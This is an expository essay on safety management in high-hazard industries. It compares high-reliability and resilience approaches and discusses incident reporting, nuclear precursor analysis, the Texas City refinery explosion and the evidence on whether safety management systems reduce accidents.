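Being able to recover from a failure does not help the people it has already harmed. Katzman (1988), in a review of Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety*, recommended anticipation for familiar technologies whose failures are not catastrophic, and a general capacity to respond for unfamiliar ones. That leaves the hardest case, an unfamiliar technology whose first serious failure could be catastrophic, because nobody can predict the failure well and recovery may be impossible. Wildavsky accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, and Short quotes his advice to "sample the unknown in small doses". This is good advice as long as a small trial cannot cause a large accident.

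So the choice depends mostly on how well people understand the hazard and whether they can undo the harm. Short also asked whether it is fair for some people to suffer from errors that others learn from, a question of principle that better knowledge of the hazard doesn't settle. An operator who volunteers for a risky trial has agreed to the risk, which someone who lives next to the plant may not have done.

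### Following procedures or adapting them

HRO researchers and resilience engineers can seem to disagree about how much staff should vary the way they work. Haavik, Antonsen and colleagues (2019), in *HRO and RE*, point out that operators in many HROs avoid situations that nobody has analysed, and keep the system predictable by following procedures strictly. Resilience engineers often cite the cybernetician Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, which implies that people need at least as many different responses as there are kinds of disturbance, so they want staff to have more ways of working.

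Haavik and colleagues consider the two strategies more complementary than they look, and the loss of control on United Airlines Flight 232 in 1989 suggests why. Debris from a failed engine disabled all three hydraulic systems, so the crew could no longer move the control surfaces. No procedure covered this, but the crew had about three-quarters of an hour to experiment and worked out how to steer by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines. More than 180 people survived the crash landing. A crew with an engine fire during take-off has only seconds to act, so it needs a response it has already rehearsed.

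Evidence from ordinary flights is mixed on whether breaking rules is dangerous. In the Line Operations Safety Audit, which Robert Helmreich and colleagues reported in 2000, trained observers recorded crews' errors from the cockpit. Only 2% of deliberate departures from the rules had consequences, compared with 69% of errors due to a lack of proficiency. But crews who broke a rule were almost twice as likely to make other kinds of error. Careless crews may do both, or some crews may have broken rules while trying to recover from a mistake. Either way, a departure from procedure is worth recording, but it is weak evidence of danger by itself.

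The approaches still disagree about whether a departure from procedure counts as a failure. American airlines must investigate reports of non-compliance, while resilience engineers, according to Haavik and colleagues, don't necessarily regard an adapted procedure as non-compliance. A regulator needs a written standard to hold anyone to account, so more information won't end this conflict. Managers can reduce it by changing procedures that no longer fit the work. The plant, for example, could check that the outflow gauge is reliable, then add the glance at it to the written procedure and teach it to the new operators.

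### Central standards or local judgement

Perrow thought that some systems need both central and local control, and that the two are incompatible. Tight coupling requires central control, because people have no time to confer and must all follow one plan, while interactive complexity requires local control, because only the people on the spot can work out what is happening. The Berkeley researchers replied that an organisation can switch between the two, as aircraft carrier crews did.

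*Safety II professionals* (Provan, Woods and colleagues, 2019) likewise distinguishes two modes of safety management, one that relies on centralised control and one that guides people as they adapt. In a study of French air navigation, *Comparing HROs and RE in the light of safety management systems*, Deharvengt, Pariès and colleagues (2019) developed a grid of four modes, which separates how far an organisation plans its responses in advance from how tightly it controls front-line staff. For example, an emergency commander may improvise the plan and still expect everyone to obey it, while a team may make its own decisions within rules written years ago by someone else. Deharvengt and colleagues place HROs close to one of the four modes but find some resilience in all of them.

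Local authority can be hard to keep even where it seems to work. Haavik and colleagues describe a children's intensive care unit that gave bedside nurses more training and more power to decide. Deaths fell during the change and very few staff left. But the unit's leaders constantly had to protect the arrangement from the rest of the hospital, and the unit eventually went back to its old ways. We can't be sure that the nurses' new authority reduced the deaths, because there was no comparison with a similar unit that hadn't made the change. The case suggests that switching between central and local control is harder in a hospital than on a ship at sea, where outsiders interfere less.

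A sensible division of decisions between operators and central rules depends on how far each decision's effects spread. An operator can safely decide which gauge to read first. But if each shift chose its own alarm level, the incoming crew might take silence to mean that the tank was at most 90% full when it was at 95%. Dekker and colleagues list an incomplete picture of the system's state among the known consequences of a poor handover. The plant therefore needs one alarm level for all shifts, even if the operators know more about the tank than the person who sets the level.

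### Counting failures or studying normal work

Weick called safety a "dynamic non-event" because people constantly adjust what they do so that nothing happens. Hollnagel objected that nobody can count things that don't happen, and proposed treating each success as an event instead. Haavik and colleagues concede that this is largely a play on words, but think it reflects a difference in what researchers study. HRO researchers mainly study how organisations work, while resilience engineers study how people get a particular job done.

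The difference in wording reflects a factual disagreement. *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (2022) attributes success to everyday adjustments that Hollnagel also finds behind failures, while HRO researchers started by assuming that unusually safe organisations do something others don't. Suppose the tank overflows one night after an operator has silenced the alarm. Operators also silenced it on all the nights when the tank didn't overflow, so that habit alone can't explain the overflow. But if a new operator was on duty that night and didn't look at the gauge, then that night did differ from the others.

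Studying success has its own difficulties. An observer can't record everything about a normal shift, and Haavik and colleagues argue that choosing what matters for safety requires some idea of what could go wrong. A good record on one kind of accident may also reveal little about the risk of another. Senior managers were on the *Deepwater Horizon* oil rig to celebrate its record on occupational accidents just before a blowout destroyed it in 2010. Dutch railways once had an exemplary safety record for passengers but a dire one for track workers. Good results can also be due to luck, as Flight Safety Foundation's *LAO Concept Note 5* (2022) acknowledges in its guidance on learning from routine operations.

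How much an organisation gains from counting failures depends on how many it has. Dekker and colleagues, following the French researcher René Amalberti, argue that in moderately safe industries, such as chemicals, minor incidents involve much the same factors as accidents, so collecting reports of them helps to prevent accidents. They expect this to help less in airline flying, where accidents are extremely rare and usually arise from unusual combinations of events. On that argument, a chemical plant should keep counting its alarms, and an airline has more reason than the plant to study normal flights as well.

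### Attempts to join the approaches

Dekker and colleagues call resilience engineering "a kind of action agenda of HRO". They want organisations to check whether anyone still discusses risk when the statistics look good, and whether somebody has the authority to refuse a risky decision. They also warn against "distancing through differencing", which means dismissing an accident elsewhere because the circumstances were different. Managers of a second plant might ignore the first plant's alarm problem because their tank holds a different chemical, even though both tanks use the same sensor.

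They are less comfortable with safety management systems. They accept that these systems may have made aviation safer, but object that quality assurance tends to assume that someone can check each part separately and add up the results. The American rule now partly meets this objection by requiring organisations to consider the interfaces between parts.

In a special issue of *Safety Science* on HRO research and resilience engineering, Haavik and colleagues advise against fully merging the two fields. They found few open disagreements between them, and they argue that researchers in each field study questions that those in the other neglect. That is a good reason to keep the research separate, but a plant manager with one budget and one crew still has to combine the findings.

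Some evidence suggests that the approaches can coexist. Samu and Kiernan (2025), in *Advancing Aviation Safety Through In-Time Safety Management*, cite a 2022 study by Teske and Adjekum, in which aerospace organisations that followed HRO principles more closely also tended to have more effective SMSs. This is only an association, and well-run organisations may simply be good at both. Muecklich (2023), in *Safety and reliability in aviation*, reviewed 77 aviation studies based on Perrow's theory, HRO research or resilience engineering, and found that they dealt mainly with air traffic control and flight operations, so other jobs are covered much less well.

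The most ambitious combination is in-time aviation safety management, which a panel of the US National Academies recommended in 2018. An ordinary SMS relies largely on periodic audits and investigations after the event. In an in-time system, software would continuously combine data on the flight, the aircraft's condition, the weather and nearby traffic to estimate the risk, and would warn the crew or the airline's operations centre while they could still act. If an approach was becoming unstable, for example, the pilots could abandon the landing before they reached the usual checkpoint. The system would use the results to update its risk model.

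Samu and Kiernan want to combine this with resilience training and with learning from all operations, in which airlines study routine flights through recorded data, voluntary reports and observers in the cockpit. They cite a finding that pilots deal with malfunctions or other abnormal situations on about 20% of flights. Their paper argues for the idea but doesn't test it. NASA and others have built prototypes, including one that assesses risk on board a small drone in flight, but the version for airlines is still largely a concept. Like an auditor, software that looks for unstable approaches works from a list of hazards, though much faster. Preparing for hazards that aren't on the list would depend on the pilots, who may not report what they see if they think the airline will use the data to punish them.

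False alarms could be a serious problem. Suppose the software monitors 1,000 flights, of which ten are heading for an unstable approach. It detects nine of them, but also gives a warning on 5% of the other 990, or about 50 flights. Only about 15% of its warnings would be genuine, and pilots might soon treat them as the operators treat the tank alarm. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.5% would make nearly two-thirds of the warnings genuine. Samu and Kiernan suggest ranking alerts by priority and suppressing some of them during busy phases of flight. The airline would have to keep checking whether any of the suppressed warnings were genuine.

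## Which warning signs can be measured, and do they predict accidents?

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, and all 92 people on board died. The crew had misunderstood when they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

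### What people report

After the crash, the FAA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) so that such warnings would reach everyone. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports.

If a pilot accidentally breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within ten days, the FAA can still find the pilot in violation, but it normally imposes no fine or suspension. This protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents, or pilots the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it publishes a report.

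Safety specialists call this kind of bargain a just culture. The organisation punishes recklessness but not honest mistakes. A common way to tell them apart is to ask whether a colleague with the same training would probably have done the same thing. The operators who silenced the tank alarm in the last section would pass this test, because most of the crew did it. The test is sensible for deciding whether to punish someone, but poor for judging whether a practice is safe, because a whole crew can gradually adopt an unsafe one.

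According to the National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024), the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) received more than 106,000 reports in 2023, and anyone can search the published ones. Anonymity encourages people to report, but it also makes it hard to examine a particular incident in detail.

The reports are also a biased sample. The ten-day rule gives pilots a strong reason to report a wrong altitude that radar has probably recorded, but less reason to report a poor decision that nobody else noticed. *Why Learning Opportunities From Aviation Incidents Are Lacking*, an analysis of 2,208 voluntary reports by European airline pilots, found that the number of reports depended on the type of error behind the incident, and that opportunities to learn were particularly scarce for incidents caused by bad decisions. Pierobon (2026), in *Trusting the Process*, adds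 that voluntary reporting works only if people believe that somebody will respond. Reports may therefore fall because an airline has stopped responding to them, even if incidents are just as frequent.

### What recorders and observers catch

In flight-data monitoring, recorders on the aircraft log its speed, position, control movements and other data, and software flags any value outside set limits (an "exceedance"). An airline can use this to check every flight for unstable approaches without depending on anyone's willingness to report them.

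Flight-recorder data show what the aircraft did, but often not why. The National Academies point out that a recorder may log a change in the autopilot's mode without logging whether the pilot pressed a button. The analyst then can't tell whether the pilot or the autopilot made the change, or whether the pilot pressed a button and was confused when nothing happened. Radio conversations are in separate logs, and matching them to the flight takes so much work that analysts do it only in special cases.

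Fixed limits may also miss failures like the Mars Polar Lander's, in which every part works as specified and no reading exceeds its limit. The National Academies recommend deciding during design which data to record, because changing flight-critical software after certification is expensive.

Observers who ride in the cockpit on ordinary flights, as in the Line Operations Safety Audit, can see some things that leave no trace in the flight data, such as one pilot catching the other's mistake before it affects the aircraft.

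But observers can watch only a small share of flights. If an airline audits 300 flights and a problem occurs on one flight in 100, the observers have a 5% chance of never seeing it. If the problem occurs on one flight in 10,000, that chance is 97%. Line observation is therefore better for studying common habits than for finding rare hazards. Crews may also be more careful with an observer behind them.

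Airlines can find rarer hazards by pooling their data. The US industry does this through the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme, which combines data from airlines, the FAA and others under strict rules about access. According to the National Academies, the programme took more than 15 years to develop, partly because airlines and unions had to agree on who would see the data and how it could be used.

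### More danger or more candour?

The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *Assessing the Health of Aviation Safety Reporting in Bizav* treats reporting figures as a strong indicator of an effective safety management system (SMS). On that view, if an airline's pilots filed 60 reports of unstable approaches last year and 90 this year, the increase may show that the SMS is working rather than that flying has become more dangerous.

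The number of reports is the number of events multiplied by the share that people report, so the count alone can't show whether events or reporting changed. Flight data provide an independent count of events. The airline makes 30,000 flights a year, and its flight recorders showed 300 unstable approaches last year.

| | Pilots' reports | Unstable approaches in flight data | Share reported |
|---|---|---|---|
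| Last year | 60 | 300 | 20% |
| This year, if danger has increased | 90 | 450 | 20% |
| This year, if candour has increased | 90 | 300 | 30% |

Danger and pilots' willingness to report it can also change together. If the recorders showed 600 unstable approaches, the number would have doubled while the share reported fell to 15%, and the rise in reports would understate the problem. A manager who looked only at reports could miss a serious deterioration if pilots became afraid to report at the same time.

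The comparison is less useful for events that recorders don't capture. Pilots who report 30% of their unstable approaches may report a much smaller share of their poor decisions, as the European study suggests. The manager could still track the share of unstable approaches that pilots report each year, since a sudden fall would suggest that they trust the reporting system less.

Two sets of reports can also be used to estimate the total number of cases, including those nobody reported. The FAA's *Aviation Voluntary Reporting Programs* describes an arrangement that combines reports from pilots and air traffic controllers. Suppose pilots report 60 cases in which an aircraft strayed from its assigned altitude, controllers report 50, and 15 cases appear in both sets. Controllers then reported a quarter of the cases that pilots reported. If they also reported a quarter of all cases, there were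 50 ÷ 0.25 = 200 in total, of which the two groups together reported 95.

Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. It assumes that a pilot's report doesn't make a controller's report more or less likely. In practice, both are more likely to report a dramatic event, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

### How close did a reactor come to damage?

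Counting events, even accurately, gives a trivial event the same weight as a near disaster. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a nuclear power station in Ohio, and operators cut back the emergency cooling because of a misleading gauge reading. The reactor was at low power, and they found the open valve in time. Eighteen months later, much the same sequence of events melted part of the core at Three Mile Island, where nobody had told the operators about Davis-Besse.

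The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) then set up the Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which estimates how close each reported event came to damaging a reactor core. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), contractors fully review about 100 to 200 event reports from power stations a year and eliminate about 85% of them. Analysts examine the rest using a computer model of the station. They generally call an event a precursor if it carried at least a one-in-a-million chance of core damage, and a significant precursor if the chance was at least one in 1,000. The NRC reports significant precursors to Congress.

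#### A storm at Duane Arnold

On 10 August 2020, a storm damaged all six external power supplies to the Duane Arnold nuclear station in Iowa. Both emergency diesel generators worked. Debris clogged a strainer in the cooling-water supply to one of them, but operators bypassed the strainer. External power returned to the safety equipment after about 25 hours, and the reactor was undamaged.

To estimate the danger, analysts set the probability of losing external power to 1, because it had happened, and marked the clogged strainer as failed. Most equipment that had worked kept its usual probability of failure, because it could have failed. The result is a conditional core damage probability, the chance of core damage given what had already gone wrong.

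In the model's most likely path to damage, both diesel generators fail, both of the steam-driven pumps that could supply the reactor with water fail, and nobody restores power within half an hour. The estimated chance of this was about 2.3 in 10,000. The NRC's *Final ASP Analysis* (2021) puts the total chance of damage from all paths at an average of 8 in 10,000 after allowing for uncertainty in the inputs, with a 90% uncertainty range of 1 to 20 in 10,000. Without portable emergency equipment, the average would have been about ten times higher.

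The NRC had first calculated one in 1,000, which would have made the storm a significant precursor. The NRC's *Public Meeting on Risk Insights Associated with DAEC Derecho* records that analysts revised their treatment of power recovery after comments from the station's operator and an industry group. The revision may well have been correct, but the uncertainty range includes the threshold either way, so decisions about the station should not depend much on whether the average falls above or below it.

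#### The hole at Davis-Besse

Davis-Besse had a much worse problem in 2002. Cracks in the fittings on the reactor's lid had let acidic cooling water leak out, probably for six to eight years, and the water had eaten a cavity through the lid's thick steel. Over an area of about 16.5 square inches (106 square centimetres), only the thin stainless-steel lining held back the reactor's pressure.

Inspectors then found two other faults. After a large leak, pumps would eventually have to reuse water collected in a sump at the bottom of the building, but paint and insulation could have clogged the sump's screen. Even a little fibrous debris in this water could also have damaged the high-pressure pumps.

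Nothing had ruptured, so analysts calculated how much the three faults had increased the chance of core damage over one year. The table shows the main paths to core damage, using probabilities from the NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005).

| Path to core damage | Calculation | Probability in the year |
|---|---|---|
| Large break; sump clogs; cooling not recovered | 0.03 × 0.2 × 0.8 | 0.0048 |
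| Medium break; operators don't cool the reactor fast enough; high-pressure pumps fail | 0.015 × 0.06 × 1 | 0.0009 |
| Medium break; sump clogs; cooling not recovered | 0.015 × 0.03 × 0.5 | 0.0002 |
| Small break; operators don't start the cooldown; high-pressure pumps fail | 0.17 × 0.001 × 1 | 0.0002 |

These add up to about 6 in 1,000, which matches the NRC's published result. The station's normal yearly risk was about 6 in 100,000, so the faults had made core damage about 100 times more likely.

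In the model, the faults also worsened one another. The damaged lid alone would have added about 6 in 10,000 to the risk, and the sump and pumps only a few in a million each. Together they added ten times the sum of these figures, so a safety manager who scored each hazard separately would have greatly underestimated the risk. The damaged lid made a large leak more likely, and the other faults made such a leak harder to survive.

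The exact figure is less certain than the conclusion that the danger was serious. In its models, the NRC had previously put the chance of a failed sump at 5 in 100,000 for every reactor of this type, based on a study published in 1989. For a large break at Davis-Besse, analysts now used 1 in 5, which is 4,000 times higher. Varying such assumptions gave overall estimates from about 2 in 1,000 to 3 in 100, any of which would have made Davis-Besse a significant precursor.

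But the programme depends on what stations report, and they usually don't have to report the failure of one pump when a second could do its job. Most of the models also leave out fires and floods inside the station. The analysis can be slow too. The final analysis of Davis-Besse appeared almost three years after the hole was discovered. The programme is better at ranking known problems and revealing dangerous combinations than at finding hidden damage like the hole at Davis-Besse.

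No reactor at an American power station has melted since 1979, so nobody can check these probabilities against a series of accidents. Through 2024, the most recent significant precursor was at Davis-Besse in 2002. This record is encouraging, but if the models leave out an important path to an accident, they will give events on that path scores that are too low.

### Texas City and the wrong indicator

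On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's oil refinery in Texas City were restarting a tower that separated liquid hydrocarbons. They overfilled it. The level gauge showed less than 10 feet of liquid and falling, while the real level rose past 150 feet, and a separate high-level alarm failed to sound. Liquid poured out of a vent stack, formed a cloud of vapour and exploded. Fifteen people died and 180 were injured.

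The US Chemical Safety Board's 2007 report found that managers had relied on a low personal injury rate as a sign that the refinery was safe. The rate mostly reflected accidents such as falls and cuts. It was a poor measure even of deaths, because it counted a death as one case, the same as a broken wrist. Three people had died in major incidents at the refinery in 2004.

Better warnings were available. The same stack had released flammable material in eight serious incidents, and the liquid had risen too high during most start-ups of the tower. These events often injured nobody, so they had little effect on the injury rate. A refinery that cuts its falls from 20 to 10 a year by repairing its stairs may halve its injury rate even if dangerous releases rise from one to five a year.

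In 2010 the American Petroleum Institute published Recommended Practice 754, a standard for measuring process safety, which means preventing major fires, explosions and releases of dangerous substances. It divides indicators into four tiers. The right-hand column shows how they apply to a tower like the one at Texas City.

| Tier | What companies count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases with serious consequences, or above a large threshold quantity | Escaping vapour catches fire and badly injures a worker. |
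| 2 | Releases with lesser consequences, or above a smaller threshold | A smaller quantity of vapour escapes without igniting. |
| 3 | Challenges to safety systems | The liquid rises above its safe limit during a start-up. |
| 4 | Weaknesses in operating discipline and management | The test of the high-level alarm is overdue. |

Companies use the first two tiers to compare themselves with others. The lower tiers are mainly for a site's own use, because equipment and limits differ between plants. Tracking Tier 3 would have given a manager at Texas City a warning at most start-ups.

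The standard expresses Tier 1 and 2 events as a rate per 200,000 hours worked, which can mislead. A refinery with two events in a million hours has a rate of 0.4. If it brings in contractors to repaint the offices the next year and total hours rise to 1.5 million, two events give a rate of 0.27. The rate has fallen even though the refining equipment hasn't changed, so the manager should also look at the number of events.

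Tier 4 measures are leading indicators. The refinery could check them by seeing whether units with more overdue alarm tests later exceed their safe limits more often. If they don't, the alarm tests may be badly designed, or staff may be signing for tests they haven't done.

### Why people find near misses reassuring

Managers can draw the wrong conclusion from the right numbers. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested this in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). Students, NASA staff and space contractors read about a manager who had skipped important checks before launching an unmanned spacecraft. In one version, the mission went well. In another, a design flaw caused trouble, but the craft kept working because the sun happened to be in the right position. In a third, the sun was in the wrong position and the same flaw destroyed the mission.

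The manager made the same decisions each time. People judged him much more harshly when the mission failed, but they rated him about as highly after the lucky escape as after the trouble-free mission.

In another experiment, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through a dust storm. All had the same estimate of the danger, but some also learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. Those participants were more willing to drive on. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that the earlier escapes had made the danger feel smaller, even though people still knew the official probability.

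These decisions were hypothetical, and real engineers have more time to think and colleagues to argue with. But the history of the space shuttle's O-rings suggests that more time and discussion don't always prevent bad decisions.

If people do not know the risk, some reassurance from a good outcome is reasonable, because the outcome is at least weak evidence that the risk is low. But they should not overlook the part luck played. When the bakery's van slides over an empty crossing, the slide shows that its brakes are poor, even though nobody happened to be walking there at the time.

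The way an organisation describes a near miss can change how people respond to it. In a 2012 study, Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that people took fewer precautions when a near miss was described as a disaster that did not happen, but more when it was described as one that almost happened. Describing a near miss as "no injuries, van undamaged" may therefore encourage the driver to carry on as before. It would be just as accurate, and more useful, to report that the van stopped two metres past the crossing, four minutes before the school run.

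Peter Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley looked for the same pattern outside the laboratory in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (2016). They applied a statistical model for counts of rare events to records of US airlines from 1990 to 2007. The model compared each airline with itself over time, which controlled for lasting differences between airlines, such as one always being more careful than another.

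Researchers found that airlines had fewer accidents after their own accidents, after accidents at other airlines, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious. The researchers found no improvement after near misses that gave no clear sign of serious danger.

This fits the experiments but is weaker evidence about the cause. Airlines may have ignored the less alarming events, or many of those events may have had little to do with accidents. Crews probably also reported them less consistently, which would make any benefit harder to detect. The study doesn't show that investigating every minor event would prevent accidents, but airlines have good reason to examine some that don't look frightening.

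### When do minor events forecast major ones?

The usual argument for collecting minor events comes from Herbert Heinrich, an American insurance official. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), he estimated that for every accident causing a major injury, there were 29 causing minor injuries and 300 causing none. People often draw these numbers as a triangle and conclude that reducing the minor events at the bottom will also reduce the major injuries at the top.

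Heinrich's original records have not survived, so nobody can check his ratio. The ratio also described accidents of the same kind, but managers often apply his triangle to everything that goes wrong at a site. That would be valid only if every kind of event were equally likely to become serious.

Suppose a chemical plant has 990 slips a year, each with a one in 10,000 chance of killing someone, and 10 tank overflows, each with a one in 100 chance of causing a fatal accident. The slips and overflows each cause about 0.1 fatal accidents a year. Halving the slips would cut the total number of events by almost 50%, while halving the overflows would cut it by only 0.5%, but either change would reduce the expected number of fatal accidents by about a quarter. If an overflow could kill 15 people at once, halving the overflows would save far more lives than halving the slips.

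Some evidence supports a weaker version of the triangle. Patrick Yorio and Susan Moore (2018) studied more than 25,000 American mining establishments over 13 years, and found that those with more lower-severity incidents were more likely to have a later death. The link is plausible in mining, where a moving vehicle or falling rock can cause either a bruise or a death. The finding doesn't show that a refinery can forecast explosions by counting minor injuries.

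Minor events help predict a serious accident when they belong to the same sequence of events and people record them consistently enough to notice a change. The United crew's near miss and the high levels in the Texas City tower met the first condition almost perfectly. An organisation can look for other such events by working backwards from an accident it fears and counting how often each earlier step occurs. Precursor analysis also estimates how likely each event was to escalate, so ten overflows can matter as much as 990 slips.

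This method works only for paths that somebody has drawn. *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a review of the lessons for the US Energy Department, contrasts the Shuttle's O-ring damage, an obvious predictor in hindsight, with the less closely related events before the discovery of a hole in the reactor's lid at Davis-Besse. But the station did have clues. Nuclear Engineering International reported that staff saw acid deposits on the lid in 1998 and attributed them to a leaking flange, which probably was the source of some. By June 1999, filters in the radiation monitors, which normally needed changing once a month, were clogging much faster. The company had an explanation for that too, and the hole went undiscovered for almost three more years.

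## Do these approaches reduce accidents?

Staff at Davis-Besse noticed several signs of the leak and explained them away, so an organisation can collect the right signals and still come close to disaster. To find out whether a safety programme prevents accidents, researchers have to compare what happened with what would have happened without the programme. This is much easier for everyday injuries than for disasters.

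### Why a fair comparison is difficult

Suppose a group of factories adopts a certified SMS, one that an outside auditor has checked against a published standard. Over five years, their injuries fall from 8 to 4.8 per 1,000 workers a year, a drop of 40%. But injuries at uncertified factories also fall, from 10 to 7.5, a drop of 25%, because newer machines have better guards. If the certified factories had only followed this trend, their rate would have fallen to 6. The best estimate of the system's effect is therefore the drop from 6 to 4.8, or 20%.

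Comparing the two groups only at the end would overstate the effect, at 36%, because the certified factories were safer to begin with. The corrected comparison, which economists call a difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the system. That assumption would be wrong if the certified factories had also replaced their old machines sooner.

Major accidents are usually too rare for this method. Suppose an SMS multiplies the accident rate by *r*, and researchers compare two equally large groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, they need the group without an SMS to have about

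7.85 × (1 + 1/*r*) / (ln *r*)²

accidents. For a 20% reduction, *r* is 0.8 and the answer is about 355. At 10 injuries per 1,000 workers a year, researchers could reach that number by following about 35,000 workers in each group for a year. At one accident per million flights, they would need 355 million flights in each group. The two groups together would take up roughly 20 years of the world's commercial flights at recent traffic levels.

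A randomised trial would remove the problem of safer companies choosing to adopt an SMS. But *SMS Under the Microscope* (Darby, 2013) points out that few flight departments would give an SMS to half their operations and deny its presumed benefits to the other half. It also suggests that people may work more safely just because a new system makes them think about safety. That would still be a benefit, but it might fade, and a cheaper programme might achieve as much.

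### The evidence in 2012

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) commissioned Thomas's review, which described the SMS as an arbitrary collection of activities. Thomas searched seven databases for peer-reviewed work published since 1980 and found 2,009 articles, but only 37 measured the effect of an SMS, or part of one, on safety. The table divides these 37 by kind of harm and kind of evidence.

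| Harm the SMS was meant to prevent | Objective measures | Self-reports only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday workplace injuries | 15 | 8 | 23 |
| Rare catastrophic accidents | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Total | 19 | 18 | 37 |

Self-reports are a particular problem when the same person describes both the safety system and its results. If the bakery's owner rates both her procedures and how safely her driver works, she may rate both high when she is cheerful and low when she is gloomy. A researcher who surveyed 100 such owners would find that higher ratings for procedures went with higher ratings for driving, even if neither affected the other.

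Most of the 15 studies that measured everyday injuries objectively found some benefit. In two of them, companies with a certified SMS had significantly lower accident rates. But researchers disagreed about which parts of an SMS were responsible. In Thai construction, fewer accidents were associated with incident investigation, audits, subcontractor management and safety incentives. In American manufacturing, they were associated with hazard identification, tracking of hazard controls and health promotion. A Spanish team credited quality-management tools and giving workers more power, among other things.

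Thomas suggests that the effort an organisation puts into the whole system may matter more than any one component, which would explain why the lists differ. But well-run companies may put more effort into everything and have fewer accidents, and most of these studies could not separate the two explanations.

There was much less evidence on catastrophes. One of the four objective studies used a standard audit of SMS components at hazardous sites in Europe, and the scores predicted neither injuries nor leaks of dangerous substances. An American team found no real relationship between everyday safety and major accidents. In the British offshore industry, management commitment and health programmes were associated with lower accident rates. Only five of all 37 studies concerned aviation or shipping, and none concerned railways. The only randomised trial did not measure whether anyone was safer.

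In the opening summary of his review, Thomas writes that safety management systems (SMSs) do "appear to reduce accidents" in high-risk industries, but in his discussion he concludes that even the latest research could not adequately answer the question. Zhelev, de Bell and colleagues (2025) repeat the favourable conclusion in *The implementation of Safety Management Systems in healthcare*. They cite the review as having concluded that SMSs improved safety in aviation, shipping and rail, although it contained no railway studies.

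Thomas also argues that some parts of an SMS are obviously useful even without studies, and notes that nobody has run a randomised trial of parachutes either. For example, a company has to find out what caused an accident to stop it from happening again. This is a good argument for investigating accidents, but a weaker one for a whole SMS. A parachute has a huge and immediate effect, whereas an SMS has many parts that draw on the same staff time. Thomas warns that companies keep adding components and rarely drop any, so the parts that matter may get less attention.

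### Better evidence on workplace injuries

An earlier review, *Effectiveness of occupational health and safety management system interventions* (Robson, Clarke and colleagues, 2007), was more cautious. It found 13 studies of adequate quality and rated only one of them highly. The results were mostly positive and none were negative, but the review could not recommend for or against these systems because the studies were few, mostly weak, and covered very different systems. Journals may also be less likely to publish a study in which a safety programme failed, which would make the published results look too favourable. The institute behind the review stressed in *Workplace health and safety management systems show promise* (2007) that the systems had not been shown to be ineffective.

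In *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) used larger data sets to make a stronger comparison. They linked records for 1995 to 2016 from some of the world's largest certification bodies to government injury data for individual American workplaces. The standard was OHSAS 18001, the basis for today's ISO 45001. They found that safer workplaces were more likely to seek certification, so they matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared the changes in each group, as in the factory example. They estimated that certification reduced injuries and illnesses by 20%.

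This is the best evidence that an SMS can reduce ordinary injuries, but it depends on employers' records. In testimony to Congress, David Michaels, who headed the US workplace safety agency under President Obama, cited an official estimate that the government survey captures only 40% to 70% of workplace injuries. If certified employers went from recording 60% of their injuries to recording 48%, the data would show a 20% fall even if just as many people were injured. If certification instead made staff more willing to report injuries, the true benefit would be larger than 20%.

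*OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014) examined 211 American manufacturers and also found that safety improved after certification. The gains were larger at firms with more complexity and tighter coupling, the two properties that Perrow thought would make accidents inevitable. This suggests that formal management is more useful in such firms. The study doesn't test Perrow's theory, though, because 211 manufacturers are far too few to reveal a change in the rare accidents he was writing about.

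Reviewers still find little evidence on whether these approaches reduce accidents. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Occupational safety and health interventions* (2025), written by RAND Europe researchers, covers 53 reviews published since 2015, but only two focused on organisational and management interventions. Many of the underlying studies lacked objective measures. For example, some tested what workers knew about safety after a training course but didn't check whether fewer of them were hurt.

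### A national programme in Dutch hospitals

Between 2008 and 2012, the Netherlands ran a patient safety programme based explicitly on the SMSs of high-risk industries. Every hospital had to have a certified SMS and work on ten clinical priorities, such as medication safety. Researchers measured the results by checking samples of patient records for harm that the hospital might have prevented. Zhelev and colleagues report the figures below.

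| Measure | 2008 | 2011–12 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with potentially preventable harm, first analysis | 2.9% | 1.6% | −45% |
| The same, after corrections | 2.0% | 1.4% | −30% |
| Hospital deaths that were potentially avoidable, first analysis | 5.5% | 2.6% | −53% |

The first analysis implied that avoidable deaths in Dutch hospitals had fallen from about 1,960 a year to 970. The corrected analysis of preventable harm allowed for changes in the mix of patients and for similarities among patients in the same hospital. These patients share staff and equipment, so 200 records from one hospital contain less information than 200 records from 200 hospitals.

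Statisticians measure this loss with the factor 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of records per hospital and ρ is the correlation between patients in the same hospital. With 200 records per hospital and a correlation of only 0.01, the factor is about 3. A sample of 4,000 records would give about as much information as 1,300 independent ones.

After the corrections, the fall in preventable harm was no longer statistically significant. Even if nothing had changed, a difference this large would appear about one time in ten. The programme may still have worked. A 30% fall would be a major achievement, and the sample may have been too small to confirm it. But the later surveys, in 2015–16 and 2019, found no further decrease.

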